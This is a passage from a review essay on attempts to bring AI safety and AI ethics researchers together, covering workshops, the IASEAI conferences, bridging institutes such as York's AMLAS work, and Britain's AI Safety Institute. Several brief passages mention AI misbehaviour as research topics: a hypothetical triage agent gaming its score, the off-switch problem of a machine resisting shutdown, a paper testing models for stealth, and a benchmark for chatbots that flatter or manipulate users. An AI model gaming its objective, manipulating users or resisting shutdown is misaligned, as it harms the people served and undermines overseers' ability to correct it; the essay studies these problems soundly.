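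By October 2021 the project had a consortium. *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), an entry in an online directory of standards groups, gives its purpose as building an interactive knowledge base by consensus and its status as "active", but nobody has updated the entry since. Seven of the eight Landscape leaders helped organise the 2024 AISafety workshop, yet Pedroza and colleagues mention neither the map nor the consortium in their summary. CLAIS is therefore probably dormant. Researchers who later needed a list of safety topics made their own, as Roytburg and Miller did with their keywords.

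The project delivered workshops, a draft set of categories and a consortium, but apparently no map that the field uses. It also left a working group from engineering, machine learning and the long-term risk community, and most of its members were still running a workshop together five years later.

### How AIES changed

AIES, which AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery founded in 2018, began with a wider scope than its present reputation suggests. The call for the next meeting, AAAI/ACM's *2nd Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and Society* (2018), lists "value alignment, safety and security" first among its concerns, before bias, accountability, privacy and jobs. The foreword to that meeting's proceedings, AAAI/ACM's *AIES'19* (2019), says the founders started the conference because they believed only work across disciplines could make AI "safe and beneficial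 for everyone". A year later, AIES published Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument against dividing research into near-term and long-term.

The ninth conference took place in Malmö, Sweden, in October 2026. Smith (2026), in *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*, lists its six paper sessions:

- bias and discrimination
- work and education
- law, regulation and accountability
- health and care
- auditing and evaluation
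- generative AI and human vulnerability

None of the sessions has alignment or loss of control as its theme. Research that tests models for dangerous abilities could fit into the session on auditing, and a paper on chatbots that encourage delusions could fit into the last session. One of the four keynote speakers, Tadayoshi Kohno, drew lessons for AI ethics from 25 years of computer security research. The panel and the other three keynotes covered governance, human rights and the limits of responsible AI.

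Session titles are weak evidence, because a safety paper can appear under any of them, but they are consistent with Silva's finding that safety researchers rarely publish at ethics conferences. The conference has also changed how it describes itself. In the 2026 proceedings, it invites work on "morality, law, policy, psychology, the other social sciences, and AI", without mentioning safety (AAAI, 2026). AIES has been fairly good at bringing computer science together with law and philosophy, with programme chairs from each field.

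### One workshop at Stanford

A workshop on "sociotechnical AI safety" at Stanford aimed more directly to get safety researchers talking to people who study fairness and accountability. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, summarises the talks. Shazeda Ahmed opened with her ethnographic account of the safety community's closed networks, and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic and two researchers from Google DeepMind presented their work to the same audience.

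Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT gave the talk that best joined AI safety and AI ethics. He showed that safety researchers' formal arguments about proxies, the measurable targets that stand in for what people really want, also support wider participation in building AI. Suppose a hospital's AI agent is scored only on how quickly critical patients see a doctor. It can lengthen everyone else's wait without lowering its score, and the better it gets at raising the score, the more of the doctors' time it will take from other patients. A safety researcher would say the objective is incomplete, and an ethics researcher would say nobody asked the patients with minor injuries what the score should include. They are describing the same fault, and adding those patients' waits to the score would help with both complaints.

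Ganguli described recruiting members of the public online to write the principles for training a model. The resulting model did modestly better on bias tests than one trained on the researchers' own principles. The DeepMind researchers had collected rules from focus groups of people from marginalised American communities. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned how much such methods can do, since nobody is sure how to interpret the results of this late stage of training. A model may also keep biases it learned earlier from a much larger body of text.

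Safety engineering was also represented, with Shalaleh Rismani proposing STPA as a way to identify risks. Participants noted that some groups were missing, chiefly community advocacy groups. Seth Lazar, a co-organiser, was already planning further events to build up the subfield. The label "sociotechnical AI safety" has at least lasted, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still used it in 2026, though that isn't due to one workshop alone.

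### Voting theory as common ground

SC4AI (social choice for AI ethics and safety), a more specialised series, has lasted longer. It lists five workshops since 2023, including one due in Montréal in February 2027. Social choice theory is the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. It is relevant to AI safety because training a model on human feedback involves that step.

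Suppose the hospital asks three equally large groups how the agent should order the queue:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Children first |
| Doctors | Longest wait first | Children first | Sickest first |
| Patients | Children first | Sickest first | Longest wait first |

Two out of three groups prefer "sickest first" to "longest wait first", two prefer "longest wait first" to "children first", and two prefer "children first" to "sickest first". These majority preferences form a cycle. Because a reward model gives each option a single score, it can't reproduce the cycle, and its scores will conflict with at least one of the majority preferences.

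Neither community can solve this problem by repeating its usual advice. Consulting everyone, as an ethicist might advise, still requires choosing a way to combine people's answers, and an engineer who advises optimising the reward has already chosen one. The workshop's organisers include computer scientists and a philosopher, and the programme has breakout groups as well as talks.

The workshop is "non-archival", so papers presented there don't count as publications, and authors may bring work they have published elsewhere. This makes it easy for people from several fields to attend, but leaves little record of what they did together. The use of social choice in AI alignment has spread a little beyond the workshop series. At the first IASEAI conference, Evi Micha presented an alignment method based on one form of social choice.

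### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

IASEAI is the most deliberate attempt to bring both fields into one organisation. It was founded in 2024 and is based in Paris, with Stuart Russell as its president. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of the association's first public question-and-answer session, reports that IASEAI had 136 affiliated organisations by January 2026, relied entirely on volunteers, and took no donations from companies. Russell and the executive director, Mark Nitzberg, both held their posts temporarily.

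The association refuses corporate money, which removes a common objection from ethics researchers, several of whom have lost jobs at technology companies. But without that money, it can't easily pay for the slow work that volunteers tend to drop, as may well have happened with the Landscape's map.

Its council started from about 50 proposals and chose goals for community-building, research, policy and education. The policy goals draw on both fields:

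- a right to know whether one is talking to a machine
- privacy for conversations with AI
- limits on autonomous weapons
- protection for children against emotional dependence on AI
- "red lines", or behaviours that a developer must show a system will not exhibit before releasing it

The red lines combine the fields' concerns in a single rule, covering self-replication, advice on biological weapons and impersonating a human. Russell suggested setting a different tolerance for each. People might accept a system impersonating a human once a month, but for extinction he proposed something like one chance in 100 million per year. Safety engineers think about severity and likelihood in this way, and it puts present and catastrophic harms on the same scale. However, Russell accepted that nobody can yet calculate such risks for a language model.

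### Paris, February 2025

The first conference ran for two days at the OECD's headquarters, just before the French government's AI Action Summit. ICT4Peace, a peace foundation that took part, lists ten keynote speakers. Five work mainly on the safety of powerful AI: Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Anca Dragan of DeepMind and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The others were Margaret Mitchell; Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental harms; the journalist Maria Ressa; the economist Joseph Stiglitz; and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

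Tegmark's institute had published the pause letter, and Mitchell had helped to write the angry reply. Despite this quarrel, less than two years later they spoke at the same event and recommended similar things. According to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), one attendee's report, Tegmark called for inspections of new models, similar to American drug approval, and argued that people need AI tools, not AGI. Mitchell said that "Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed."

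The parallel sessions leaned further towards safety. ICT4Peace lists six tracks: global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability, and controlling real systems. Manipulation is a natural subject for both fields, but none of the track names suggests fairness or labour. SCTY found those subjects mostly among the posters, including one on consent and "digital colonialism" and another on cultural differences in the values people want a model to have. Environmental harms were "less prominent" and came up mainly in Crawford's talk. An ethics researcher could reasonably have felt somewhat marginal away from the welcoming main stage.

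The closing panel was more mixed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has studied the divide, chaired it, and the panelists included Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Toby Ord, a philosopher of existential risk.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that attended, had a different complaint. Its *IASEAI '25* (2025) says that the conference "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety", and that the discussion needs people who are sceptical of regulation. This complaint is about the range of opinions, while the worry about tracks is about disciplines, and a meeting could do well on one and badly on the other. Mitchell and Tegmark, for example, come from different communities, but neither is the kind of sceptic the group had in mind.

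The conference ended with a ten-point call for binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research. At the summit a few days later, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration, and the American vice-president warned that too much regulation could strangle the industry.

Meeting at the OECD's headquarters didn't give the conference influence either. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025), the organisation was to launch a framework there on the second day of the conference, which AI developers would use to report on how they follow a G7 code of conduct. Governments and officials had settled the framework before the first keynote.

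### UNESCO, February 2026

The second conference ran for three days at UNESCO's headquarters. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, about four times as many as came to the Seoul workshop that July.

People at a conference that size can still spend all three days with others from their own research community. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one session on human values and social norms. The session had at least seven presentations, on subjects including human rights, democratic values, video evidence in journalism and political bias in language models. Only one speaker came from an institute concerned with the long-term future, and she argued that AI research should aim to amplify human abilities instead of building intelligent agents.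 One session is weak evidence, but this one looks like an ethics and policy session that happened to be held at a joint conference.

The proceedings are better evidence. AAAI Press published them in July 2026, with up to ten pages of content for each paper, so authors got a proper publication to show an employer. IASEAI lists 58 papers in all, ordered by the first author's surname. The 25 that run from Li to Scher are close to an arbitrary sample, and their titles sort roughly like this:

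| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | Testing frontier models for stealth |
| Ethics and present harms | 7 | Whether AI companies keep their environmental promises |
| Both | 6 | Interpretability for people who use AI for mental health support |
| Neither in particular | 4 | Who controls data centres outside the United States |

Six of the 25 sampled papers combine the fields. Using keywords, Roytburg and Miller classed only 9 per cent of papers at mainstream conferences as mixed, so IASEAI may well attract more work of this kind. The comparison is loose, because another reader could easily classify three or four of the sampled papers differently, and with such a small sample the true share for the volume could be well below a fifth or above a third. One of the six is Roytburg and Miller's study, which describes IASEAI as "explicitly positioned at the intersection of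 safety, ethics, and alignment" and measures how few people work at that intersection.

Most of the other papers were published together but did not involve collaboration between the research communities. For example, the test for stealth ends on page 556 of the volume and the study of environmental promises begins on page 557 because the papers are in alphabetical order.

The sample is unusually broad, however, and includes all four communities. One paper covers homologation, the official approval a type of vehicle needs before it goes on sale, and another covers simulating rare road situations for self-driving cars. There is also a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early, a study of bias in images and text, and two papers that apply control methods to keep learning systems or chatbots within safe limits. This breadth is an achievement for an association that was two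 years old, given that AISafety attracted few ethics papers and AIES attracts few safety papers.

### Attendance and results

The meetings' results vary widely on the five levels of integration. The table gives the highest level at which each meeting has achieved anything, even something small.

| Meeting | Highest level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AISafety | Methods | A few papers that use engineers' techniques on machine learning |
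| AI Safety Landscape and CLAIS | Authors | A joint plan by engineers, AI researchers and long-term risk researchers |
| AIES | Venues | Some safety papers, though few |
| Stanford workshop | Problems | One argument about proxies that serves both fields |
| SC4AI | Methods | Voting theory applied to alignment |
| IASEAI | Problems | Roughly a quarter of sampled papers |

None of the joint conferences or workshops has been shown to affect decisions. IASEAI has come closest to trying, by seeking liaison status with ISO, the international standards body. A liaison organisation can comment on drafts and join technical discussions but can't vote on the final standard. An ISO standard that included a test from each field would be a much stronger result than another call to action.

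Shared benchmarks are also hard to credit to the meetings. The 2025 posters included DarkBench, which tests whether chatbots manipulate their users, for example by flattering them or favouring the developer's own brand. Both fields have reasons to use it, but it was built before the Paris conference, which gave it an audience. A benchmark designed by researchers who first met there would be better evidence that the meetings led to shared work, but nobody seems to have recorded one.

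Joint papers would be the easiest result to check. Someone could take pairs of safety and ethics researchers who attended the 2025 conference and count how many had written together by 2028. That count alone would be weak evidence of the conference's effect, because people who choose to attend a mixed conference are probably more willing than most to work with the other side. A fairer comparison would use authors whose papers narrowly missed acceptance, since they were just as keen but had less reason to travel to Paris. IASEAI has the reviewers' scores needed to identify both groups.

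## What have the bridging institutes achieved?

Institutes can pay engineers and machine learning researchers to work on the same problem for years, rather than just introducing them as a conference does. The best result so far comes from the University of York, where the two groups wrote a method for assuring machine learning. The NHS and Britain's military aviation regulator now point manufacturers to it. The other institutes have mostly published papers, run research projects and trained people, and often the only account of the results comes from the institute itself or its funder.

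Eight bodies have tried to connect groups that worked apart. None of them covers all four communities.

| Institute | Whom it mainly connects | Main funding |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York | Safety engineering and machine learning | £13.9 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2017–28 |
| Institute for Assured Autonomy, Johns Hopkins | Engineering and machine learning, with some policy | $30 million from the university |
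| Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), Northwestern | Machine learning, safety engineering and ethics | $7 million over three years from Underwriters Laboratories |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Long-term risk and policy | Donors and research grants |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Ethics, philosophy and long-term risk | £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust |
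| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Machine learning safety and long-term risk | More than $17 million in grants linked to Open Philanthropy |
| Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), UK | Ethics, the humanities and industry | The Arts and Humanities Research Council |
| Partnership on AI | Ethics, industry and campaign groups | Companies and foundations |

Most of these funders supported bridging work close to their existing interests. Lloyd's Register Foundation is the charity that owns a ship-classification company, and Underwriters Laboratories became known for testing electrical goods, so both were natural funders of safety engineering. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was already worried about transformative AI. None of them had an obvious reason to fund aircraft engineers, sociologists and extinction researchers to work together.

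### How York's method works

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in January 2018 under John McDermid and became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in April 2024. According to the university, McDermid had worked on neural networks for Rolls-Royce engines in the early 2000s.

The York team's best-known product is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), released in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains it using the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. Developers work through six stages while they build the model. Each stage has a template for part of a safety case, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence.

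| Stage | What the team has to show | For the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What the whole car needs from this component | It finds a sign within 80 metres in 95 per cent of video frames, places it to within 1.2 metres, and sees a sign that isn't there in under 1 per cent of frames |
| 2. Requirements | The same needs, in terms a model developer can test | An accuracy score of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and on damaged or half-hidden signs |
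| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | There are enough pictures of signs in fog |
| 4. Learning | The model and the training suit the requirements | The team records why it chose this type of model |
| 5. Verification | The model works on data it hasn't seen | The score stays above 0.90 in the thickest fog the car should meet |
| 6. Deployment | The model still works inside the car | The team repeats the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer, and monitors it on the road |

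Safety engineers contribute most at the start of a project. They might ask how many stop signs a careful human driver misses, then work out how many signs a self-driving car will pass, how many frames it will record of each, and how much room it needs to brake. A machine learning team on its own would probably start from the accuracy score, because it knows how to improve that.

It is easy to make a mistake when translating one field's terms into the other's. The score in the example is mean average precision, which combines how many signs the detector finds with how often its detections are right. A detector that found 90 per cent of the signs and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90 and pass. But it would miss the sign in 10 per cent of frames, twice as many as the first stage allows. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number is rarely enough, and require the team to show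 that the new target satisfies the original ones. That check should catch this mistake, provided somebody on the team understands both targets.

The limit on false alarms also makes sense only for the whole car. A camera that records 30 frames a second records 1,800 a minute, so an error rate of 1 per cent would produce 18 phantom stop signs every minute. The car can't brake for each one, but it could wait for five detections in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. They aren't independent, because an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in one frame will probably look like one in the next. The car could therefore still brake for the board even if the model met its developers' target.

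### Who uses it

According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, industries around the world have used the method since 2022. The centre cites three published examples: a satellite that detects wildfires, software that recommends treatment for sepsis, and emergency brakes that react to pedestrians. York researchers helped write the publications on the first two. The satellite company, Craft Prospect, tried AMLAS on a simulated mission and told the centre that it was using the method in later work.

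The third example is the most useful because Borg and colleagues wrote it independently. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the whole process, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and presents the resulting safety case. Paterson and colleagues welcome it as an impartial test of the method's benefits and limits. It shows that people outside York can follow the instructions, but SMIRK, the braking system, was a research project rather than part of a car on sale.

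The sepsis project is a better example of communities working together. Clinicians, machine learning developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe and how the software's advice could lead to them. Paterson and colleagues say this was difficult because so much about sepsis is uncertain, and that these decisions shaped how the developers trained the model.

AMLAS has also been used to address hazards found after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe software for diagnosing prostate cancer that was in clinical use and going through trials. Its users ran into hazards that the designers hadn't listed. For example, the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map, an error that a test counting only correct diagnoses would miss. The team went back to the first stage and revised the hazard analysis.

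Two public bodies direct manufacturers to AMLAS. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, adapts it for makers of health technology. The University of York reports that NHS Digital had reviewed a draft of AMLAS in workshops with two manufacturers, so NHS Digital helped shape the method it later recommended.

NHS Digital added points that York's engineers had left out of AMLAS. It asks manufacturers to involve clinicians in finding hazards, because engineers alone are unlikely to find them correctly or in time. It also notes that none of AMLAS's four tests for data explicitly covers bias. Hospital records can be relevant, accurate, complete and, by some definition, balanced, and still reflect years of unequal treatment. The health service therefore recommends safety requirements aimed specifically at unfair discrimination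 between groups of patients, which brings an ethics problem into an engineering method.

The guidance also covers who monitors the model once it is running, a question the hospital with the triage agent would face. NHS Digital wants the manufacturer and the hospital to agree this in advance. If a manufacturer claims it can monitor safety without the hospital's help, the hospital should ask for evidence.

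Britain's military aviation regulator had no obvious part in writing AMLAS, so its interest is stronger evidence of the method's reputation. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) lists AMLAS as one of four sources of guidance "available for consideration" by anyone who wants approval for an aircraft system that uses AI, though applicants don't have to use it. The regulator also recommends that early systems use models that stay fixed after training, the kind AMLAS suits best, with conventional software to keep their behaviour within limits.

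York's influence on formal standards is harder to separate from the work of its own staff. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS has supported ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body, then showed how to apply that specification. Hawkins also co-wrote the 2025 paper on AMLAS, so this isn't independent adoption, though the committee may well have valued his expertise.

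AMLAS has reached the fourth of the five levels of integration, shared methods, and has some influence on the fifth, shared decisions. Nobody appears to have compared the safety of systems built with and without it. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating whether AMLAS is practical and produces clear safety cases.

### What York has done about frontier AI

AMLAS mostly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Paterson and colleagues say they are not mainly concerned with large language models, so a hospital couldn't just apply all six stages to the model behind its triage agent. It could use the first stage, which covers what the hospital needs from the agent, and the last, which covers how staff will know when the agent stops working. The middle stages are designed for developers who can inspect the training data and state in advance what a correct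 answer looks like.

Other researchers have begun to extend the method. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for systems that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops templates for cars whose models handle both images and language and lists AMLAS among the recent methods for assuring machine learning.

It also lists York's BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which the centre published in March 2025. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, the BIG argument covers both technical and sociotechnical safety for the whole system. If so, it brings York closer to the ethics community than AMLAS does, but the foundation funded the work and is not a neutral judge of it.

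People from York have also engaged with the long-term risk community. Ibrahim Habli, who helped write AMLAS, is one of the three York researchers who criticised frontier developers' safety cases for leaving out most of a system's life. Francis Rhys Ward moved from York's programme to Imperial College London to study how AI can learn human values, according to his 2020 post for the University of York. He is only one person, but having worked in both communities, he could explain each to the other.

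York now trains more people. Britain's main research funder pays for a doctoral centre there, called SAINTS, which opened applications to its first students in December 2023. If they take the usual four years, they will finish around 2028, when the foundation's grant runs out. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, already supports two of the doctoral places, according to its *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*.

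The Centre for Assuring Autonomy was still active in 2026, when its researchers and DNV's exchanged visits. In April 2025 it announced funding to study how frontier models could be used safely in fully self-driving vehicles. Lloyd's Register Foundation counts 26 earlier demonstration projects, in fields that include shipping, space and healthcare (*Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review*). The review comes from the centre itself, so it is better evidence of how widely York has worked than of what the work achieved.

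### Johns Hopkins made its departments share projects

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy started with more money and had a simpler way to make people collaborate. *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy* (LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues, 2021) describes a $30 million investment by the university president's office. The engineering school and the Applied Physics Laboratory, which does a lot of defence work, run the institute jointly, and each of its first ten projects had leaders from both. The ten projects shared $6.5 million over two years, an average of $650,000 each, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Advancing Safety of AI and Autonomous Machines in Society* (2021).

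Some of these projects combined methods in ways a pure machine learning group might not have tried. One put monitors around learning algorithms that control city infrastructure, so that conventional software could take over. Another joined neural networks to physical models and mathematical proof. A third looked for ways to check that a new version of an autonomous system still did what the old version did well, which matters for any AI product that changes every few months.

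The rule about joint leaders guaranteed collaboration between two employers, but not between distant disciplines. Philippe Burlina and Yinzhi Cao led the project on fairness in healthcare and cars, and also helped to lead the project on fooling image recognition. They were well qualified to study how an attacker could exploit a model, but they didn't share the lead with an ethicist or social scientist, who might have asked different questions about fairness. Only the project on policy for self-driving vehicles had leaders from outside the two founding organisations. They came from the school of public health.

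In 2020, the year these projects began, Aryeh Englander gave a talk at Johns Hopkins about how little the AI safety and assurance communities knew about each other. The institute was well placed to fix this on the assurance side. But LaPointe and colleagues wrote about drones, vehicles, hospitals and cities, and none of the ten projects was about keeping control of very capable AI.

Little is public about how the projects were later used, and most of what we know about them comes from Johns Hopkins. In 2024, the institute led the university's part in the consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute. Its executive director, James Bellingham, comes from marine robotics, and he was still listed under that title in December 2025, in the programme for a workshop on robots in space, Johns Hopkins APL's *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*. The institute therefore seems to have survived,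 but its effect on how anyone outside Johns Hopkins builds AI is unclear.

### Northwestern and the idea of a safety mark

Underwriters Laboratories tests products such as lamps and toasters and lets the safe ones carry its mark. In 2022 it began paying Northwestern University to host CASMI, committing $7 million over three years. The two run the centre jointly. They have also sponsored eight projects at seven institutions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Partnering to Fund New Research*.

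CASMI's clearest joint product came from a January 2023 workshop of AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other industries. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, reports that the participants agreed the field should identify the types of harm AI causes, work out which systems tend to cause which harms, measure the harms, repair existing systems, and finally prevent harm from new ones.

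They began with the problem of defining safety. People might call an AI system safe if it causes no harm, if it does more good than harm, or if it causes less harm than whatever it replaced. In the Jabalpur simulation, critical patients waited less with the triage agent than when everyone was seen in order of arrival, but longer than under fixed rules. Judged by that wait alone, the agent would improve safety in a hospital that sees patients in order of arrival and reduce it in one that uses fixed rules.

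Einarsson and colleagues divide harms into those to individuals, to groups and to society. They also argue that scale matters as much as severity, since an app with millions of users can do great damage by making each one slightly unhappier. Engineers and ethicists can then put a car crash and a biased hiring system on the same chart. Extinction and loss of control don't appear on it, and they don't include the long-term risk community among the groups they want to help found the field.

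Einarsson and colleagues' account of causes is less convincing. They say that harm to individuals usually comes from bugs or poor development, and harm to groups often comes from biased data. But the American scheduling software that gave Black patients the longest waits made accurate predictions. Leveson's followers would also object that people can die even when every part works as intended. Einarsson and colleagues accept this for harm to society, but not clearly for harm to individuals or groups. Comments at the workshop were unattributed, so we can't tell whether a safety engineer there made this objection.

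The workshop's main proposal was an audit for AI that would serve the same purpose as the Underwriters Laboratories mark for electrical goods. The laboratory can't ban a dangerous lamp, but manufacturers want its approval. The mark worked partly because insurers had money at stake in preventing fires. An AI mark would need somebody with a similar stake. It would also have to cover products that, unlike electrical goods, change after they are tested.

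CASMI won a Chicago Innovation Award in 2024, but no AI product appears to carry a mark resulting from its work. Its original three years of funding should have ended in 2025, but CASMI still named UL Research Institutes as its sponsor in mid-2026, which suggests that the partnership continued.

### Cambridge and Berkeley

The Cambridge centres tried to join communities that disagreed about which problems mattered. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016, with a broader interest in ethics and how people imagine AI. Both centres have been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity since late 2023, so researchers who study extinction and those who study present harms now formally belong to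 the same institution.

The institutes' best-known joint product is the argument that dividing AI research into near-term and long-term camps is a mistake. Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the existential risk centre, made it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. A year later Jess Whittlestone, also of the Leverhulme Centre, made a similar case with Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024.

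It is hard to say who adopted the argument, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few other papers that bridge the two fields. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped to lead the AI Safety Landscape, the project to map the field, which has probably stalled. Cambridge gave people who wanted to work across the divide a place to do so, but most researchers elsewhere carried on as before.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had a narrower aim and produced more mathematics. Stuart Russell and colleagues founded it in 2016, and its faculty have included psychologists as well as computer scientists. Open Philanthropy recommended an initial grant of about $5.6 million, and later grants added more than $12 million. Much of the center's work turns the long-term risk community's worries into problems that machine learning researchers can study.

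The off-switch game is a good example. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published it in 2017 as an answer to the problem of the coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off. In their version, the machine wants whatever the person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose that a triage agent is considering a change to the queue. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the change is worth 10 points to the nurse and a 40 per cent chance that it costs her 10. It has three choices:

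- make the change: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- propose the change and let the nurse stop it: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by leaving the switch with the nurse, because she stops the change only when it would be bad. If the agent were certain that the change was good, it would gain nothing by waiting for her, so its willingness to be stopped depends on being unsure whether the change is good.

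The value of the third choice also depends on the nurse. If she is so busy that she approves everything, it is worth only 2 points, the same as going ahead without her. A safety engineer would ask about her workload first. The mathematics shows under what conditions a machine has a reason to accept correction, and hazard analysis could show whether the hospital meets them. Combining the two would be real integration of methods and would need people from both York and Berkeley.

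The centre's influence is easiest to trace through its people. Anca Dragan went to work on safety at Google DeepMind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who gave the talk on proxies at the Stanford workshop, moved to MIT. Russell and the centre's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, became leaders of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The centre began with machine learning and long-term risk, and it has therefore supplied much of the leadership for a wider attempt to include ethics.

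### Working with companies

The humanities were largely missing from the American engineering institutes. BRAID, led by researchers at the University of Edinburgh with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC, tries to bring the humanities into the development of AI. It has funded fellowships in which researchers work with companies and public bodies. An old complaint about ethics research is that developers can't act on it. The fellowships address this because a researcher who spends months with a company finds out what its staff can change. The main account of the results is the programme's own publications. BRAID's purpose is to connect the humanities with people who build and use AI, so we shouldn't expect it to bring in safety engineers or extinction researchers.

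The Partnership on AI has worked on a wider range of topics, from fairness and labour to safety-critical AI. Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google's DeepMind and other technology companies announced it in 2016, and by 2024 it had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries. One of its products, SafeLife, is a simulated world for testing whether a learning agent avoids side effects, the first problem listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In 2023 it also published guidance on deploying large models safely.

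Its most useful product may be the AI Incident Database, which it launched in November 2020 to record cases of harm caused by AI systems. A separate non-profit took over the database in 2022. Einarsson and colleagues wanted to use it, together with the experience of safety workers from older industries, to classify harms and find out which systems cause them. It is one of the few products we can trace from one bridging institute to another. Engineers have long learned from accident records, and ethics researchers need documented cases, so both have reasons to use it. But the database depends on reports, so it is more likely to include spectacular failures than less visible harms, such as when a patient waits too long and never finds out why.

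The Partnership has been less successful at changing its members. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It complained that campaign groups had a shrinking role, and that the Partnership had not changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult such groups regularly. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while some member companies sold facial recognition. The Partnership was still operating at the end of 2025. Its board then included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation alongside Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its chair worked for Apple.

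## Do governments and campaigners bring the fields together?

Governments and campaigners have combined concerns that researchers usually keep apart, but governments soon separated them again. Britain founded a state institute to study both biased AI and loss of control, then dropped bias from its work fifteen months later. The main international report on AI safety dropped its section on bias in its second edition. Campaigners have recently moved toward combining the concerns. In November 2026, a consumer group and three other non-profits sued five AI companies, using executives' warnings of human extinction as evidence.

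### Britain's institute starts broad

In September 2023 the British government announced a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, and its Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, the directors of BRAID, objected in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* that technical expertise alone would not make AI safe.

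Vallor and Luger pointed to older failures. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body, and cars killed women at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the pandemic. The summit's organisers wanted to prevent "significant harm" and keep AI aligned with "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger asked which technical expert could judge whether a harm to somebody else was significant, and whose values "our" referred to.

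The oximeter is a good example because a device can be accurate on average and still be unsafe for some patients, which both an ethics researcher and a safety engineer would object to. But Vallor and Luger exaggerate when they credit interdisciplinary teams with almost all the effective tools for AI safety. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, came from the armed forces and computer security, and technical staff at AI companies now do much of it.

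By November their criticism looked partly out of date. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for the new body's first tests: help that models could give to criminals and weapon-makers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and BRAID was named among the programmes to build on. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Early in 2024 the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts.

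The institute could hope to test the same unreleased model for both discrimination and deception, which few universities could do. It was never a regulator, and its founders ruled out any responsibility for release decisions.

### Bias drops out

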